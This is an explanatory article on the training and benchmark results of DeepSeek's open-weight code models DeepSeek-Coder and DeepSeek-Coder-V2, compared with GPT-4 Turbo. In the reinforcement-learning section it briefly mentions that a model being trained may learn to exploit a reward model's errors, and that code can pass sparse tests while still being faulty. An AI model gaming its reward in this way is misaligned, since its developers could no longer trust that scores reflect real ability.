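# DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2: open code models compared with GPT-4 Turbo

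## The first DeepSeek-Coder: background, training and results

DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are language models that write code. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released the first in November 2023, in sizes up to 33 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), and the second in June 2024, with 236 billion parameters. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the training data, training code and licence are also open. DeepSeek reported that the second model matched GPT-4 Turbo, a leading closed model from the American company OpenAI, on tests of coding and mathematics. Newer models, including DeepSeek's own, have since far outperformed both.

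High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI models to choose its investments, funded DeepSeek. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, quoted the fund's plan to "create a new independent research group, and explore the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Fortune (2025) dates the announcement to April 2023 and the start of the research group, under Liang Wenfeng, to May. The group became a separate company, DeepSeek, in July. *DeepSeek Coder 33B*, a page in the research organisation Epoch AI's catalogue of models, dates DeepSeek-Coder's release to 2 November, less than four months later.

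A language model processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words or single symbols. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, it learns to predict tokens in a huge body of text and code. This produces a base version, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on requests and good replies turns the base version into an instruct version, which is meant to do what the user asks. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. For code, its size determines whether the model can process only one file or a good part of a project at once.

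DeepSeek entered a field with two well-known open-weight code models. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal et al., 2023) presented a 15.5-billion-parameter model from BigCode, an open research collaboration. BigCode trained the base version on 1 trillion tokens of permissively licensed GitHub code and gave it a context window of about 8,000 tokens. In August, *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring et al., 2023) described how Meta had trained its general-purpose model, Llama 2, on a further 500 billion tokens, most of them code, in sizes up to 34 billion parameters (a 70-billion version came months later). The strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were closed, so users could send them requests but could not download them.

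### The training data

*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that source code made up 87% of the first model's training text. Another 10% was English text about code, from GitHub's documentation pages and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the last 3% was Chinese articles unrelated to code.

The team collected the code from public GitHub repositories created before February 2023 and kept files in 87 programming languages. It then applied much the same filters as those used for StarCoder. These removed files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters or that had any line over 1,000, files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters were letters, web pages with little visible text, and data files that were very short or very long. This left 32.8% of the original volume. The team later used a compiler and a quality model to remove code that had syntax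 errors or was hard to read.

DeepSeek then added its own step of sorting the files in each project so that the model would read a file only after the files it relies on. Earlier code models mostly learned from single files in no particular order, but real programs are spread over many files that depend on each other. To find the right order, the team searched each file for lines that declare a dependency, such as "import" in Python or "include" in C.

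In a three-file project, for example, utils.py might hold helper functions and import nothing, while model.py imports utils.py and train.py imports both. The algorithm counts each file's unmet dependencies, picks the file with the fewest, and lowers the count of every file that imports it.

| Step | utils.py | model.py | train.py | File picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | utils.py |
| 2 | done | 0 | 1 | model.py |
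| 3 | done | done | 0 | train.py |

Computer scientists call this a topological sort. The textbook version picks only files with a count of zero, so it gets stuck when files import each other in a cycle. Suppose utils.py also imports model.py. The two files now depend on each other, the counts start at 1, 1 and 2, and no file qualifies. DeepSeek's version picks the file with the lowest count, even if that count isn't zero. Here it picks utils.py or model.py, which lowers the other's count to zero, and then continues. One file in the cycle ends up before a file it depends on, but the project stays in the training set in nearly the right order. Finally, the algorithm joins the files into one long training example, with a comment at the top of each file giving its path.

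GitHub is full of copied code, and language models learn better without the duplicates. To remove them, DeepSeek compared whole repositories and kept or dropped each as a unit. Deduplicating file by file could have deleted utils.py from one project because another had an almost identical copy, leaving the first project's model.py to import a missing file.

The last filter removed contamination, meaning test problems or their solutions in the training data, which inflates a model's score. The team removed any code that shared a run of ten tokens with the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP or the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. For test strings of three to nine tokens, it looked for exact matches. This kind of filter catches copies but misses the same solution with the variables renamed. The team also didn't filter out problems from programming contests, which matters for one of the results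 below.

The remaining code came to 798 gigabytes in 603 million files, with Java (19%), Python (15%) and C++ (11%) the largest shares. Each model trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which 87%, or 1.74 trillion, were code. The 798 gigabytes hold fewer than 0.8 trillion characters, and a token is at least one character and usually several, so the models must have trained on the same code many times. Guo and colleagues do not give the number of passes.

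### Filling gaps, and the finished models

A model that only predicts the next token can continue a program from its end, but programmers mostly work in the middle of files. Fill-in-the-middle training (FIM) teaches a model to supply a missing stretch of code from the text on both sides of it. Consider this function:

```
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

To make a training example, DeepSeek's software cuts the text at two random places and moves the piece between the cuts to the end. If that piece is the second line, the model receives the first line, a marker for the hole, the third line, another marker, and then "total = sum(xs)". The model still predicts from left to right, but when it predicts the missing line, its input already includes the later line that divides "total".

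DeepSeek tested how often to do this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Python part of the data. The team compared rearranging none, half or all of the files, and also tried a related method that hides several pieces of a text at once. The model that saw only rearranged files was the best at restoring a hidden line and the worst at ordinary completion. Rearranging half the files left the model reasonably good at both and beat the several-pieces method, so DeepSeek adopted that rate. Meta had chosen 90% for Code Llama and had left the technique out of the 34-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-Coder therefore gave companies a new option, a large open-weight model for an editor's autocomplete. However, Guo and colleagues recommended the middle size for that job, since it averaged 80.7% on a test of single missing lines, against 81.2% for the largest.

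DeepSeek trained three models from scratch, with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. All three use every parameter for every token, unlike DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which has a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek extended the context window to 16,000 tokens with a final 1,000 training steps on longer texts, about 8 billion tokens in all. In theory the models could then handle 64,000 tokens, but the team found their output most reliable within 16,000. To make the instruct versions, DeepSeek trained the models on another 2 billion tokens of instructions and replies, a thousandth of the amount used in pre-training.

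### Results

HumanEval and MBPP were the dominant tests for comparing code models in 2023. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (OpenAI, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that the researchers wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to most published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and its code must pass an average of 7.7 tests. MBPP works in a similar way, with 500 simple Python tasks, but the model first sees a few solved examples. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first answer passes all the tests. Guo and colleagues also used versions of HumanEval in seven other languages, including C++, Java and JavaScript, and averaged the scores over all eight.

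| Model | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, 8 languages | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base versions* | | | |
| StarCoderBase 16B | 31.7% | 28.0% | 42.8% |
| Code Llama 34B | 48.2% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 49.4% | 44.7% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 56.1% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
| *Instruct versions and closed models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 79.3% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
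| GPT-4 | 84.1% | 76.5% | 80.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder clearly led the open-weight models. Its 33-billion-parameter base model beat a Code Llama of almost the same size by nine points across the eight languages and by eleven on MBPP, and even the 6.7-billion model beat that Code Llama. The instruct version beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in seven of the eight languages, all but TypeScript, but solved about four fewer problems out of 500 on MBPP. GPT-4 scored higher than the instruct version in all eight languages and on MBPP.

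These numbers can only be compared with each other. A few months earlier, Rozière and colleagues had listed GPT-3.5 at 48.1% and GPT-4 at 67.0% on the Python problems, using OpenAI's published figures. Guo and colleagues ran all the models again with one script, probably using newer versions of OpenAI's models.

The instruct version's HumanEval score may also overstate its coding ability. Instruction training raised the 33-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points on HumanEval's Python problems but by only 4 on MBPP. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which tests models on problems from recent programming contests, found that many instruct versions of open-weight models did well on HumanEval+, a stricter edition of HumanEval, but much worse on easy contest problems. Base and closed models did about equally well on both. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder instruct model was the most extreme case, scoring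 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. This may be because the instruction data resembled HumanEval.

DeepSeek also built a harder benchmark of its own, LeetCode Contest, from 180 problems set in the website's contests between July 2023 and January 2024, and wrote 100 test cases for each. The 33-billion-parameter instruct model solved 50 problems (27.8%), compared with 42 (23.3%) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 73 (40.6%) for GPT-4 Turbo. Code Llama's 34-billion-parameter instruct model solved 9.4%. DeepSeek-Coder's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo came entirely from the easy and medium problems. It solved four of the 44 hard ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo solved seven.

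A lead of eight problems is small, and contamination could account for it. Guo and colleagues warned that they could not rule it out, because both DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher on the problems from July and August. Easier contests in those months could also explain the higher scores, but *LiveCodeBench*, which sorts problems by contest date, makes that explanation hard to defend. The 33-billion-parameter instruct model's score on LeetCode problems dropped sharply for contests after August 2023, and the base model's fell from about 60% on problems from May to about zero on those from September. GPT-4 Turbo showed no comparable fall, nor did DeepSeek-Coder on problems from AtCoder, another contest site.

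DeepSeek-Coder may have seen LeetCode problems from the summer of 2023 in training, even though Guo and colleagues say that all its training code dates from before February 2023. The rule they describe selects repositories by creation date, and people who post their LeetCode solutions often add to the same repository for years. If DeepSeek downloaded the files in the autumn, a repository created in 2021 could have included solutions to problems from July 2023. This is a guess, but it fits a drop confined to one website.

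*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) found a similar drop on newer problems from a third contest site, Codeforces, and not only for DeepSeek-Coder. The 33-billion instruct model solved 32.74% of easy problems from before March 2023 and 9.03% of later ones, while Code Llama went from 10.30% to 4.52%. GPT-4 fell furthest. It solved 73.19% of the easy problems published between January 2020 and September 2021, when its training data ended, and 11.53% of those from the following two years. DeepSeek-Coder solved 12.50% of that later group, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because its training data ran well over a year past GPT-4's and may have included many problems that were new to GPT-4. It is safer to conclude that scores on old contest problems overstated both models' ability, and that neither was much good at new ones.

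### Did training on whole repositories help?

Guo and colleagues list the repository-level data among their main contributions and write that it "can significantly boost" code generation across files. They support this with an experiment on CrossCodeEval, a set of completion tasks that require information from another file. They trained one version of the 6.7-billion-parameter base model on ordered repositories and another on single files. At test time, both versions also used retrieval, in which a search tool added relevant snippets from elsewhere in the project to the prompt. The figures are the share of completions that exactly matched the original code.

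| Language | Single files | Ordered repositories | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 16.02% | 16.14% | 0.12 |
| Java | 16.64% | 17.72% | 1.08 |
| TypeScript | 13.23% | 14.03% | 0.80 |
| C# | 14.48% | 16.23% | 1.75 |

"Significantly" is a strong word for a gain that was almost zero in Python, where the single-file version scored slightly higher on a looser measure of similarity. Retrieval helped far more, raising the repository-trained model's score from 9.53% to 16.14% in Python and from 5.26% to 16.23% in C#.

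DeepSeek's experiment gave its models at most 2,048 tokens, of which no more than 512 came from other files, so it could hardly show whether a model had learned to follow a project across 16,000 tokens. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) used longer inputs in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*. They took OpenCoder, a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a 4K window, and extended the window to 16K with different training texts. They then had it complete single lines of Python that called on code elsewhere in the project. The model got 48.8% right after training on a project's Python files ordered by their distance from the file being completed, 48.4% with the files in random order, and 45.2% with single files only. Without any extension, it scored zero on inputs that long. Most of the benefit came from adapting the model to a longer window, a few points came from seeing other files,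 and almost none came from their order. Sapronov and Glukhov did not try DeepSeek's exact ordering, and a small model trained briefly may not behave like a large one trained from scratch. Still, their result agrees with DeepSeek's own table. Sorting files by dependency was a sensible idea, but neither study found a large effect from ordering files.

### Version 1.5

The first DeepSeek-Coder was weak outside programming. Epoch AI's index of general capability places the 33-billion-parameter version 23rd of the 30 models it tracked at the time of release, and 238th of 248 now. The index measures little of the model's coding ability, since most of its tests cover language, knowledge and mathematics. But language ability still matters for coding, because programmers describe what they want in ordinary language and a model that misreads the request will write the wrong program.

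DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5, which has about 7 billion parameters, by continuing the pre-training of its general language model, DeepSeek-LLM 7B. The additional training data was 70% source code, and the rest was text about code and mathematics and general text in Chinese and English. Guo and colleagues give the amount of extra training as 2 trillion tokens in the body of the paper but 2 billion in its conclusion. The larger figure is more likely, because they describe this stage as pre-training.

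Code scores fell slightly compared with the older 6.7-billion-parameter base model, from 44.7% to 43.2% on eight-language HumanEval and from 60.6% to 60.4% on MBPP. All other scores rose, including those on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, from 36.6% to 49.1%, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, from 43.2% to 62.4%. Guo and colleagues concluded that the best code models are built on strong general models.

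The comparison does not quite prove that. Version 1.5 had the general model's full pre-training as well as its own, and its data contained more mathematics and ordinary language, so some of the improvement may simply reflect more training on more relevant text. But Rozière and colleagues had tested the two starting points more directly, and with the same training budget, a model that began as Llama 2 did better than an identical one trained only on code. Version 1.5 was also trained without fill-in-the-middle and had a 4K window again, which made it less useful inside an editor. DeepSeek started from a general model again for its second code model.

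## How DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was built

That general model was DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024, a month before DeepSeek-Coder-V2. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging such models, ranks DeepSeek-V2 as the strongest open-weight model of its type at the time. To build DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the team took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 (a copy of its parameters saved partway through training) that had processed 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, 2024). Of the new tokens, 60% were source code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary text from DeepSeek-V2's training data.

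DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was built by continuing to pre-train DeepSeek-V2 with the same method but a different mix of text. This added 3.6 trillion tokens of code, about twice as much code as the first DeepSeek-Coder had seen. The added code made up about 35% of the 10.2 trillion tokens in the model's whole training, not counting any code already in DeepSeek-V2's data, compared with 87% for the first model.

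DeepSeek built two sizes this way, the main model with 236 billion parameters and a Lite model with 16 billion.

### Mixture of experts

The first DeepSeek-Coder used all its parameters for every token, so a similar model with seven times the parameters would need roughly seven times the computation. DeepSeek-V2 avoids most of this extra computation with a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks.

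Language models of this family are stacks of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 has 60 layers, 59 of which contain experts. In each of those 59, the router picks six of 160 routed experts for each token, and every token also uses two shared experts.

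Take the token "total" in the line "return total / len(xs)". The model represents it as a vector, a long list of numbers. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) set out in *DeepSeekMoE* what happens next in each of the 59 layers:

1. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens, such as the line that computed "total". Call the resulting vector u.
2. The router holds one vector for each of the 160 routed experts. It multiplies u by each of these, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each expert.
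3. A function called softmax turns the 160 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The router keeps the six largest and sets the rest to zero.
4. The six chosen experts (E) and the two shared ones (S) process u. The layer multiplies the output of each chosen expert by its weight (g) and adds everything together:

output = u + S₁(u) + S₂(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₆E₆(u)

The next token, "/", may go to six different experts. Over the whole model, each token uses 354 of the 9,440 routed experts.

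Experts usually don't divide the work neatly by subject, with one sub-network for Python and another for algebra. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study of another model, OpenMoE, in which the router assigned tokens to experts mainly by the token itself, regardless of context. This pattern formed early in training.

Most mixture-of-experts models of the period had at most 64 experts per layer, according to the same survey. Dai and colleagues argued for many small experts, because with only 8 or 16, each one has to handle unrelated kinds of text. A router that picks two of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking eight of 64 takes the same computation and allows 4.4 billion. The shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that almost every token needs, so the routed ones don't each have to learn it. Sharing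 seems to matter less than using small experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept the small experts and dropped the shared ones.

A router can also send most tokens to the same few experts early on. Those experts then get most of the training and improve, so the router sends them still more tokens, while the others learn almost nothing. Dai and colleagues added a training penalty that grows as the load becomes less even. DeepSeek-V2 also limits each token's experts to a few devices, because sending data between devices takes time.

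As a result, only 21 billion of the 236 billion parameters, about 9%, are active for any one token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the computation for training DeepSeek-V2 at 155 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a Qwen model that has 72 billion parameters and uses them all. DeepSeek-V2 needed about 40% as much computation per token, although it was more than three times the size.

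It did not save memory in the same way. The model may use any of the experts for the next token, so all 236 billion parameters have to be loaded. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 472 gigabytes. DeepSeek's model card accordingly gives the requirement as eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, which means a data-centre server. Storing the parameters less precisely, at 4 bits each, reduces their size to 118 gigabytes. Zhao and colleagues write that a PC with a suitable AI chip can run DeepSeek-V2 at nearly 20 tokens per second, fast enough for one user.

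### Shrinking the memory for long inputs

For each token, the attention part of each layer computes keys, which determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and values, which hold the information to pass on. The model stores these in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The cache grows with each token, so longer inputs need more memory.

DeepSeek-V2 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. For each token, every head uses one key and one value, each made of 128 numbers. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, or about 3.9 megabytes per token across the model. An input of 128,000 tokens would need about 500 gigabytes, more than the model itself.

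Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. A learned matrix compresses the token's vector into a short one, and two other matrices reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads from it. DeepSeek (2024) gives the equations in its report on DeepSeek-V3, a later model with the same mechanism. In DeepSeek-V2, the short vector has 512 numbers, and another 64 record the token's position. The cache holds these 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 69 kilobytes per token across the model and about 9 gigabytes for the 128,000-token input.

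That is 57 times smaller than the textbook version, but few large models still used that version. Most had groups of heads share keys and values. Zhao and colleagues give 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the advantage over such models was about five to seven times.

### The new training data

DeepSeek collected a new code corpus of 1,170 billion tokens:

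| Source | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Source code from GitHub | 821 |
| Text about code from GitHub, such as documentation and bug reports | 185 |
| Web pages about code | 70 |
| Further source code from GitHub, picked by a classifier | 94 |
| **Total** | **1,170** |

The data in the first two rows comes from repositories created before November 2023 and was filtered in much the same way as the data for the first DeepSeek-Coder. It covers 338 programming languages, about four times as many as before. To reach 3.6 trillion tokens of code, the model must have gone through the corpus about three times. The mathematics corpus had 221 billion tokens, which implies between two and three passes.

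The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team selected useful pages with a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had developed for *DeepSeekMath*, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model built on DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5. For that model, they trained a small, fast classifier on 500,000 pages of known mathematical text and 500,000 random pages, then used it to score 40 billion pages and kept the highest-scoring ones.

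The first round missed many pages because the examples were too similar, so Shao and colleagues looked for websites where the classifier had picked more than 10% of the pages. People marked the mathematical parts of those sites, and the team added the missed pages from those parts to the examples to train a better classifier for the next round. By the fourth round, nearly 98% of what the classifier found was already in the collection, so they stopped.

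For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the examples came from sites such as Stack Overflow, the documentation for the programming library PyTorch, and the mathematics section of Stack Exchange. Three rounds of collection produced the 70 billion tokens about code and all 221 billion tokens of mathematics. The team then ran two rounds on GitHub, starting from source code hand-picked for its quality, and obtained the last 94 billion tokens.

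An experiment by Shao and colleagues supports training on code and mathematics together. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on code and then on mathematics, its score on MBPP fell from 40.0% to 17.0% during the second stage. When they mixed the same data in a single stage, the model scored 39.4%. But the mixed model did worse on MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring 12.1% without using code, compared with 15.3% for the model trained in two stages. Zhu and colleagues similarly included ordinary text to preserve their model's command of language, but they report no experiment on how much text the model needed.

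They did test the new code corpus, by training base models with 1 billion parameters on the old corpus and the new one.

| Corpus | Training tokens | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, 8 languages | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 trillion | 30.5% | 26.7% | 44.6% |
| New | 1 trillion | 36.0% | 31.2% | 49.0% |
| New | 2 trillion | 37.2% | 32.0% | 54.0% |

The first two rows are the fair comparison because both models had equal training. Between them, the new corpus added 5.5 points on HumanEval's Python problems and 4.4 on MBPP. The paper's introduction reports gains of 6.7 and 9.4 points, but those compare the first row with the third, where the model had trained on twice as many tokens. More than half of the 9.4-point MBPP gain came from the second trillion tokens.

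Even the fair comparison is somewhat uncertain, since 5.5 points on HumanEval is nine problems. Scores in individual languages varied a good deal. The Java score did not change with the new corpus, and the JavaScript score fell from 38.5% to 32.9% when the model trained for longer. The average over eight languages is steadier, and it rose by 4.5 points, so the new corpus was probably better. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from newer code, the web pages or the classifier's selections.

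### From base model to instruct version

DeepSeek next extended the context window to 128,000 tokens, eight times that of the first DeepSeek-Coder. It used YaRN, a technique that rescales a model's position information to let it handle longer texts than it was trained on. DeepSeek then trained the model for 1,000 steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of 128,000, about 75 billion tokens in all.

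Zhu and colleagues checked the result with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must find a fact hidden in a long text. The model did well at every length up to 128,000 tokens. Finding one fact is much easier than understanding how the parts of a large program fit together, which the paper doesn't test at that length. DeepSeek has since moved to much longer context windows. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) cites a DeepSeek report on its V4 model with "million-token context" in the title.

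For instruction tuning, the team combined 20,000 examples about code and 30,000 about mathematics with some of DeepSeek-V2's general instruction data. The set had 300 million tokens, and the model trained on 1 billion, or about three passes through the set.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The team gathered about 40,000 prompts on code and mathematics. Each code prompt came with tests, so an answer could be scored 1 if it passed them all and 0 if it did not.

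DeepSeek used the pass-or-fail results to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is. It didn't use this score directly because some problems had few tests, and those didn't cover every case. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that averages a list and returns zero for an empty one. If no test includes an empty list, code that crashes on it still scores 1. A reward model trained on similar code that failed on other problems may give the faulty function a lower score.

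In DeepSeek's comparison, training with the reward model clearly beat training with the raw results. The evidence is narrow, since both test sets were in-house collections of LeetCode problems. A reward model can also make errors that a test can't, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them.

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced with DeepSeekMath. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and reinforces answers that do better than predicted. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, storing it would have taken roughly another 472 gigabytes.

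GRPO needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question (64 in DeepSeekMath), and the method compares each reward with the others in the group. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.412.

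| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.73 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.21 |

Training then makes every token of the first two answers more likely and every token of the last two less likely. GRPO limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model from becoming too different from a reference version of itself.

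The formula suggests another reason to prefer a reward model, although Zhu and colleagues don't mention it. With pass-or-fail scores, a problem so easy that all the answers pass, or so hard that they all fail, gives every answer an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from it. Graded scores still separate the answers, but the formula magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.55, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.45 produce exactly the advantages in the table, so the model trains on noise if the reward model's small distinctions are mostly noise.

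DeepSeek-V2 was also trained with GRPO, and DeepSeek's model card gives its scores before and after this reinforcement learning. HumanEval rose from 76.8% to 81.1% and MATH from 52.7% to 53.9%, while C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

### The Lite model

The Lite model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up about 32 gigabytes, so it fits on a single large graphics processor. DeepSeek trained only Lite to fill gaps, again by rearranging half the training texts. It trained the 236-billion-parameter model only to continue text, so an editor's autocomplete had to rely on Lite. This division was reasonable because autocomplete has to respond almost instantly, and a model with fewer active parameters runs faster.

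| Base model | Active parameters | Single missing lines | Next line in a Python project | Next line in a Java project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 86.1% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33 billion | 86.4% | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 2.4 billion | 86.4% | 38.9% | 43.3% |
| Codestral | 22 billion | 83.0% | 46.1% | 45.7% |

Lite matched the older 33-billion-parameter model at filling in single missing lines, with a fourteenth of the active parameters. But this test no longer distinguished well between good models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was only 0.3 points behind, and even the smallest DeepSeek-Coder got 81.8%. The older models score higher here than in their own paper because Zhu and colleagues counted only the first line each one produced. Predicting the next line given other files from the project was harder, and on that task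 Codestral, from the French company Mistral, beat Lite by seven points in Python.

The instruct version of Lite was better than the older 33-billion-parameter instruct model at writing new functions, averaging 65.6% against 61.9% across HumanEval in many programming languages and a stricter version of MBPP. It was worse at editing existing code, scoring 44.4% against 54.5% on 133 Python tasks from the coding tool Aider.

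### The cost of specialising

DeepSeek-V2 Chat, the instruct version of the general model, started from the same 4.2 trillion tokens of training and continued with general training. Comparing it with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gives an idea of how much the extra training on code and mathematics weakened the model's other abilities.

| Test | DeepSeek-V2 Chat | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 86.7 | 82.3 |
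| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 53.4 | 47.5 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests, judged by GPT-4) | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 8.97 | 8.77 |

The code model answered fewer factual questions correctly and was slightly worse at conversation, but it was better at reasoning. Its score rose from 81.1% to 90.2% on HumanEval, in coding, and from 53.9% to 75.7% on MATH, in mathematics. Many of the requests in Arena-Hard are about these two subjects, so its large gain on that test does not mean that it had become a much better general assistant.

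Zhu and colleagues attribute the Lite model's similar loss of factual knowledge to less web text in its training. The same explanation is plausible for the large DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which trained on about 6 trillion tokens of general data (4.2 trillion originally and 1.8 trillion in the second stage), compared with 8.1 trillion for DeepSeek-V2 Chat. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also trained on 2.1 trillion more tokens in total than DeepSeek-V2 Chat, so some of its gains may come from longer training rather than the choice of subjects.

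## Did DeepSeek-Coder-V2 match GPT-4 Turbo?

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues first call DeepSeek-Coder-V2 "comparable" to GPT-4 Turbo on code, then a few sentences later "superior" to it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on coding and mathematics tests. The press repeated the stronger claim, as in VentureBeat's *China’s DeepSeek Coder becomes first open-source coding model to beat GPT-4 Turbo*. By DeepSeek's own scores, the model was level with GPT-4 Turbo or slightly ahead at writing short programs and at mathematics, but behind at repairing real software and at working out what a program does.

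### DeepSeek's scores

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The scores below are for the April 2024 version, the newest one when DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came out. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-4o, five weeks earlier.

| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function | 90.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
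| MBPP+ | Write a simple Python function that passes stricter tests than MBPP's | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve recent programming contest problems | 43.4% | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| USACO | Solve problems from the USA Computing Olympiad | 12.1% | 12.3% | 18.8% |
| Aider | Complete a short Python exercise by editing a file | 73.7% | 63.9% | 72.9% |
| Defects4J | Fix a real bug in one method of a Java project | 21.0% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
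| SWE-bench | Resolve a reported issue in a real Python project | 12.7% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| CRUXEval-I | Find an input that makes a function return a given output | 70.0% | 75.7% | 77.4% |
| CRUXEval-O | Predict what a function returns | 75.1% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K | Solve primary-school maths word problems | 94.9% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| MATH | Solve competition maths problems | 75.7% | 73.4% | 76.6% |
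| Math Odyssey | Solve advanced school and university maths problems | 53.7% | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| AIME 2024 | Solve problems from a US maths competition | 4 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 beat GPT-4 Turbo on seven of the 13 tests and lost on six. Against GPT-4o, it won four, tied one and lost eight.

Several of the margins are tiny. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 led by about three problems out of 164 on HumanEval and by one problem on AIME, and it trailed by about one problem out of 307 on USACO. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4 Turbo solved about five more problems out of 226. The two models tied on the easy problems at 84.1%, and nearly all of the gap came from the medium ones.

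DeepSeek-Coder-V2 led GPT-4 Turbo by only three problems on HumanEval in Python, but results in other languages make its lead in writing short functions firmer. Zhu and colleagues also ran the test in the seven other languages they had used for the first DeepSeek-Coder. The new model beat GPT-4 Turbo in six of them, including C++, where it led by 6.5 points, and lost only in Bash.

GPT-4 Turbo's lead on CRUXEval is firm too, since that test has 800 functions and the gaps come to about 46 and 55 of them. Take this function:

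```
def f(xs):
    return xs[::-1][1:]
```

The function f reverses a list and drops the first item of the result. In the output task, the model has to work out that f([1, 2, 3]) returns [2, 1]. In the input task, it gets [2, 1] and has to find a list that produces it. (Zhu and colleagues swap the names of the two tasks.) The model writes no code in either task, so it can't succeed by recalling the usual solution to a familiar problem.

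Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model did worse here because it has only 21 billion active parameters. That is hard to check because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also beat GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval with the same 21 billion. Other open-weight models had a similar weakness. Before DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came out, *LiveCodeBench* had found that closed models' lead over open ones grew when the task was to repair a faulty program or predict the right output for a test.

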